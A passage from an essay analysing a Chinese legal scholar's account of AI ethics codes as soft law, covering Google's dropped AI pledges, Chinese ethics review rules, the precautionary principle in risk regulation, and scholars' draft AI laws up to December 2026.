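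Public purchasing also reintroduces state pressure to comply. Under Shen's earlier test, the fairness code remains soft for the hiring company, because it can decline certification, lose some customers and still sell to others. For a maker of police surveillance software, the state may be almost the only customer. Declining certification would then mean leaving the business, even though nobody had ordered the company to comply.

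Shen says that empirical research supports his mechanisms, but most of his examples show only that the mechanisms exist. For example, he notes that Gebru's datasheet paper had gone through eight versions and received 2,263 citations. These figures are evidence that researchers paid attention to the paper, but they give little indication of how many developers fill in a datasheet or reject a dataset because of one.

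### California's resolution and Google's principles

One of Shen's examples of soft law becoming hard law is mistaken. He writes that California has put the 23 Asilomar AI principles, which researchers and others drew up in 2017, into state legislation. The California State Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) is a concurrent resolution, itself a form of soft law, that expresses support for the principles as "guiding values". The Future of Life Institute (2018), which publishes the principles, described the vote as an endorsement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), an analysis of a nearly identical later resolution, says that the principles are not legally binding.

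The European Union is a better example. Zeng and colleagues describe how it issued ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019 and then built on such soft law when it proposed the binding AI Act in 2021. Shen's example of the Federal Trade Commission is also stronger than the California one, because a company that advertises an ethical commitment and breaks it may face legal action. But that risk gives companies a reason to promise less, or to withdraw a promise before breaking it.

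Google's AI principles show how easily a company can drop its own commitments. Shen argues that large technology companies' codes bind them to some degree, and cites the progress reports Google has published every year since it issued its principles in 2018, though he concedes that no neutral body has fully assessed these reports. According to DatacenterDynamics, the original principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed these pledges in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025). *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the revision, cited global competition for AI leadership and did not mention the deletions.

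Google continued its annual progress reports, stating in the next one that its principles, "which we updated last year", still guided its work (Google, 2026). Regular reporting is therefore poor evidence that a code constrains a firm, since the firm can report faithfully on whatever version it prefers. The old pledges may still have had some force, because Google deleted them publicly instead of quietly ignoring them, even though this did some harm to its reputation. But this constraint is weaker than Shen's account suggests, and it ended when the company changed its mind.

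Shen has a stronger case when he credits employees. In 2018, after staff protests, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Shen notes that observers attributed the decision to the protests rather than to the company's principles. In April 2026, however, Google announced a contract for classified military work. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left that October because of the company's military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying and failing to stop the deal from inside the company.

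According to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), summarising a BBC report, the contract allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google replied to its critics that it follows its AI principles when it reviews such contracts. The same kind of pressure had worked on Google over its work for the Pentagon in 2018, but it had failed by October 2026. Shen's mechanism therefore requires both that employees are free to object and that their objections threaten the company with a loss larger than the value of the contract.

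### Pressure from the press and employees in China

According to Shen, press criticism works only if public debate is open and consumers both care whether products meet ethics codes and can choose a compliant alternative. Employee protest, he says, depends on the institutions and culture that shape relations between firms and their staff. His examples of such protest are all American, and include Microsoft employees' objections to working with the immigration authorities and the 148-day strike in 2023 by 11,500 screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI.

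Chinese employees have far less room for this. The law permits no trade union outside the official federation, so no independent union can organise a strike like the screenwriters'. The press is also constrained, as the removal of Zhao Hong's article on the network ID showed. But that article criticised a government project, and criticism of companies is often easier to publish. Shen mentions the public alarm in July 2024 over Baidu's driverless taxis, which many people feared would take drivers' jobs.

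Pressure is therefore most likely to work in China against a consumer company whose conduct the authorities do not want to defend, such as a shopping app that overcharges loyal customers. It is least likely to work against a company that builds surveillance tools for the police, because the customer is the state and the users cannot switch to a competitor.

Press coverage may also influence engineers directly. McNamara and colleagues based one scenario on the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker used software to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recalled the scandal said they would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Still, the result suggests that a well-known case can influence ethical decisions even though a list of principles did not, provided that the press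 is free to report it.

### Ethics review and hard law in China

If independent pressure is weak, more depends on the state. Zeng and colleagues find that Chinese soft law on AI mostly develops from the top down, with companies responding to national policy. Megvii, Tencent and Alibaba set up ethics committees, but Zeng and colleagues found no published review cases or transparency reports from any of them. They also report that the internet industry's association has issued dozens of pledges and appeals, but companies gave little sign that these had been useful. This is more direct evidence of a deficit in China than anything Shen cites, although a committee may do real work without publishing it.

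They agree with Shen on certification and rewards for compliance, but pay more attention to how people make soft law. They want wider consultation, and they want regulators to receive and review codes written by companies and associations. Their example is a pledge that 16 carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed in July 2023. The industry association soon deleted the pledge's promise not to disrupt the market with abnormal prices, because it conflicted with the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law. Shen's theory would treat such a clause as invalid, but only a review procedure ensures that someone removes it. However, routine review by regulators could in effect turn voluntary codes into official policy.

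Zeng and colleagues also show that hard law can incorporate soft law poorly. China had more than 40 national standards on biometric technology, and those defining biometric information did not include heart rhythm. The 2021 trial rules on car data did include it, so the law would classify data differently from the standards a manufacturer had followed. Zeng and colleagues propose that legislation refer to existing standards instead of inventing new definitions. *International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance* (2026) also recommends that China combine soft and hard law and keep adjusting the balance between them.

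Ethics review is the clearest Chinese test of Shen's claim that soft law gains force when hard law takes it up. The trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which took effect in December 2023, require organisations working on AI, among other fields, to set up an ethics review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. Alibaba and Tencent created such committees by choice, but the law can now require them. Zeng and colleagues revised their article in the month the measures took effect, so their finding about missing review cases comes too early to show whether the measures work. They urged the authorities to implement the measures promptly so that companies could not use ethical principles to fend off regulation.

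The measures support Shen's claim only in part. They make the procedure compulsory, so a company that skips a required review breaks hard law. But the committee must still decide what fairness or respect for privacy means for a particular product, with much the same abstract principles to guide it as before. The hiring company could hold its review, record that the software is fair and never pay for the audit. To prevent this, the rules would also need Shen's benchmarks, and someone outside the company would have to check the result.

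## Risk, precaution and a national AI law, to 2026

An ethics review committee has to judge harms that may never happen. Chinese administrative lawyers call government action against such harms risk regulation (风险规制), and Shen worked on it well before he wrote about AI. In 2009 he published an article on quarantine decisions for H1N1 influenza, and he also wrote about risk assessment in food safety. He is not known to have applied the precautionary principle to AI or proposed a national AI law in any article or interview. His 2024 article on ethics codes is the closest guide to his views on both.

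### Quarantine, food safety and who should judge a risk

In spring 2009 a passenger who had flown from Mexico to Shanghai turned out to have H1N1. The authorities suspended direct flights and searched the country for everyone else on the plane. By 4 May they had found and quarantined all 166 passengers still in China, across 18 provinces, and none of them had the virus.

Officials had to decide on the quarantine before they knew that outcome, so it doesn't show that the quarantine was a mistake. Song Hualin (2025), in *论风险分级分类规制的法治化*, an article on regulating risks by tier, gives a common definition of risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Early in an epidemic, that probability may be unknown. If each of the 166 passengers had independently had a one-in-a-hundred chance of infection, the chance that at least one was infected would have been about 81 per cent, and quarantine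 would look prudent. If each had had a one-in-ten-thousand chance, it would have been under 2 per cent, and quarantine would look excessive.

Experts are best placed to narrow that range, but they and the public often judge risks differently. In *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴*, Qi Jiangang (2009) describes a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic asked both groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The public ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked X-rays seventh, but the public thought them much safer. Qi wants the authorities to publish consistent risk information and communicate better with the public. He would also adjust official ratings of a risk's severity to account for qualities that a death count leaves out.

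Qi's Chinese example is less convincing. In a survey during the 2003 SARS epidemic, 78.7 per cent of respondents agreed that hospitals were the easiest place to catch the disease. Qi treats this as exaggerated fear, citing medical experts who thought infection there unlikely. But hospitals were among the main places where SARS spread, so the public's fear was better founded than he suggests.

Qi (2011) argues in *我国食品安全风险规制模式之转型* that a top-down food safety system had lost the trust of consumers and companies. He proposes involving officials, experts, affected parties and the wider public throughout the process, from choosing problems to setting standards. For example, toxicologists can estimate how much of a food colouring harms a child, parents can say whether they would accept any risk of harm for brighter sweets, and a factory inspector may know that workers often add twice the permitted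 amount.

*作为治理工具的风险评估* (Risk Assessment as a Governance Tool), by Wang Guisong (2026), reaches a similar conclusion through environmental impact assessment. A developer prepares the assessment, and construction cannot begin until the environmental authority approves it. Wang thinks an authority that organises an assessment itself should give great weight to the technical body's findings. He thinks it should also hear experts and the public, because the judgement includes questions of policy.

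Officials may not have time for consultation in an epidemic. The infectious diseases law in force in 2009 contained one shortened procedure. Where a case of the most dangerous class of disease had occurred, a county government could isolate the people there at once. It had to report to the government above it at the same time, and that government had to decide immediately whether to approve. If it refused, the isolation ended. This procedure delays review of the decision but still requires it. The delay is easier to justify if the isolation is brief and waiting could spread the disease.

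Some decisions about AI are just as urgent. A regulator may need to suspend a medical chatbot within hours if it is recommending fatal doses. But an AI law takes years to write, so its drafters can't cite urgency as a reason to skip consultation.

### Strong and weak precaution applied to hospital software

The precautionary principle (风险预防原则) is the idea that lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay acting against it. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version that calls for cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Under a strong version, anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous must first show that it is safe.

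Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. Trials suggest it would save 12 lives a year by getting the sickest patients treated sooner. Doctors suspect it underrates older patients with unusual symptoms, but they have too few cases to be sure. They estimate that this fault would cause between zero and 20 deaths a year.

A weak version allows the hospital to use the software with precautions. A nurse checks every low ranking given to a patient over 70, which slows treatment and reduces the lives saved from 12 to 10. A strong version keeps the software out of use until its supplier proves that it treats older patients safely. These invented figures show the possible results for one year:

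| Choice | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 12 | 0 to 20 | 8 lost to 12 saved |
| Weak version, nurses catch three-quarters of the fatal errors | 10 | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 saved |
| Weak version, nurses catch one-quarter | 10 | 0 to 15 | 5 lost to 10 saved |
| Strong version, before the supplier has proved safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proof takes two years and the doctors' suspicion is unfounded, 24 people die under the strong version who would have been saved by unrestricted use. If the doctors' worst estimate is right, the strong version prevents a net loss of 16 lives.

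In *风险预防原则的结构化阐释* (A Structured Interpretation of the Precautionary Principle), Su Yu divides the principle into four parts. Three are that the law should authorise action despite uncertainty, that the measures should be proportionate overall, and that those who create a risk should have to provide evidence against it. The other is minimax, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example involving nurses and software, minimax favours the weak version if the nurses are careful, because its worst result is five lives saved. If they are less careful, the worst result is five lives lost, so minimax favours keeping the software out.

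The choice therefore depends heavily on whether human checks work. Nurses who come to trust the software may stop questioning its rankings. Minimax also ignores probability, so it could block useful software because of a disaster that almost certainly won't happen. Su's proposal to make proportionality depend on graded risks or probabilities would correct this, if someone can estimate them.

### What Shen's 2024 article implies

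It is not known which version of the principle Shen accepts, or which uses of AI he would restrict in advance. But his 2024 article gives several reasons to doubt that he would apply a strong version to all AI. He argues that hard law alone cannot prevent AI's risks, partly because of what Gary Marchant calls the pacing problem. Many laws assume that technology and society will stay much the same, and legislatures, regulators and courts are becoming slower to adapt.

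Shen doubts that uniform hard law could fit the many uses of AI. He also notes that regulation can harm small businesses by creating obstacles that only large companies can overcome. A general duty to prove safety would have this effect if a start-up needed much the same tests as Baidu. This is as close as he comes to weighing the harm from delayed development, and he doesn't say how much safety would justify the delay.

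Shen does not advocate leaving developers alone, however, as his criticism of determinism shows. He also compares the growing consensus on AI ethics with one that the philosopher Karl Popper saw among scientists working out how to respond to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those scientists accepted that particular threats require particular people, tools and ideas prepared in advance. This supports precaution, but preparing for a threat is a much weaker requirement than proving that a product is safe.

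One of Shen's examples suggests that hard law has a larger role than he gives it. In Arkansas, a state algorithm sharply cut the care available to some people with diabetes or cerebral palsy. Shen uses the case to show that different systems need different ethical rules. But the patients could not switch to a provider with a better ethics code. They got help in 2018, when a state judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the agency had not given the public proper notice of it. The judge needed only ordinary administrative law, the subject Shen teaches, and not a statute on AI.

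Shen expects binding rules that sort AI by risk to become more common without replacing soft law. He points to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and to the EU's AI Act, whose preamble also encourages companies to consider voluntary ethics guidelines. His position is compatible with a short general statute, several narrower ones, or more rules under existing laws. He is not known to have said when China should legislate or which regulator should be in charge.

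### The scholars' drafts

Other Chinese scholars have drafted whole statutes. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is a translation of an unofficial draft by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. The group grew out of a project on AI ethics review, part of the soft law that interests Shen. The draft relies mainly on a "negative list" of higher-risk AI. Developers and providers would need a permit for anything on the list, but would only have to file information with the regulator for other systems. A new national AI office would oversee the law.

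The permit requirement applies strong precaution only to the listed systems, so it doesn't impose the same burden on every developer. Its effect depends on how well the list is drawn, since a short list can leave dangerous systems unreviewed and a long one can make small companies wait for permits they shouldn't need. The list is also subject to the pacing problem, because technology can change before the list does, although an office can revise a list faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

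Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led a separate scholars' draft, published in March 2024. It sets additional duties for "critical AI". This category includes systems used in critical infrastructure, systems that strongly affect people's rights, and very large foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies build other products). Zhang and Zhou Hui, who led the Academy's drafting, both contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible. Its editors described support for faster legislation as the mainstream academic view, but noted considerable disagreement about the law's aims, structure and rules.

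In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) draw on the EU's experience to propose a structural compromise that combines a general law with specific rules for particular uses. They would set clear minimum standards of safety, but warn that treating everything as a security question would hurt the industry. This arrangement would meet much of Shen's objection to uniform regulation. The general law could settle who is responsible and how people complain, and leave the technical requirements for driverless cars and hospital software to separate rules.

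In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) argues for a single dedicated AI law. Wang finds that China's scattered AI rules leave gaps and sometimes regulate the same conduct twice. The proposed law would make trust its central purpose, to reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation. Yet a hospital would still have to choose between using its AI software now and waiting two years, and it could lose the public's trust either way.

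### The case for waiting

AI would still be regulated if China postponed a general law. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi of Peking University compare Chinese, British, American and European regulation in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025). They describe China's approach as binding rules on particular technologies, including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and face recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on many of these and fills gaps between other regulators, such as the drug regulator, which handles medical devices that use AI. Ling and Ma compare the relationship between the state and companies to a marriage in which the partners support and closely watch each other, but acknowledge that the partners are unequal.

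Driverless taxis show the advantages of waiting to regulate. According to Ling and Ma, the central government let several cities run trials, and Beijing adopted a local regulation once the technology was more mature. The drafters could learn from the trials what a city needs to regulate. Waiting works when a trial can be limited to a few streets and stopped after an accident, but a widely copied AI model is much harder to withdraw.

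*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that anxious legislators treat AI as one thing and its risks as if they would all arrive together. It attributes many of these risks to a mismatch between a system's capability (能) and its intelligence (智), and argues that the law should match both to the task. A program that can transfer money but can't recognise an obvious fraud would be unsuitable for a bank, though it might be harmless in a classroom exercise. This is more an argument about what the law should contain than an argument against having one, and it agrees with Shen's view that different systems need different rules.

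The strongest legal reason against waiting indefinitely is administrative law's first test, which requires restrictions to have a basis in statute. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new licence through its own rules. The Administrative Penalty Law limits the penalties it can create that way to warnings, public criticism and modest fines. Ling and Ma describe China's existing AI rules as working like prior approval for high-risk systems. Whatever the merits of Shen's doubts about uniform hard law, regulators need a statute, or at least a State Council regulation, if they want a true licensing system with the power to refuse.

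### Where legislation stands in December 2026

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's 2025 work plan used the same phrase and listed the subject for research and drafting, but did not schedule a bill for review.

In October 2025 the legislature's Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives official support to the ethics codes that Shen studies, but it creates no specific duties for developers and no penalty for ignoring a code.

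By June 2026, according to *中國人工智能立法*, China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law. In early December China still had no general AI law, and the scholars' drafts had no legal force.
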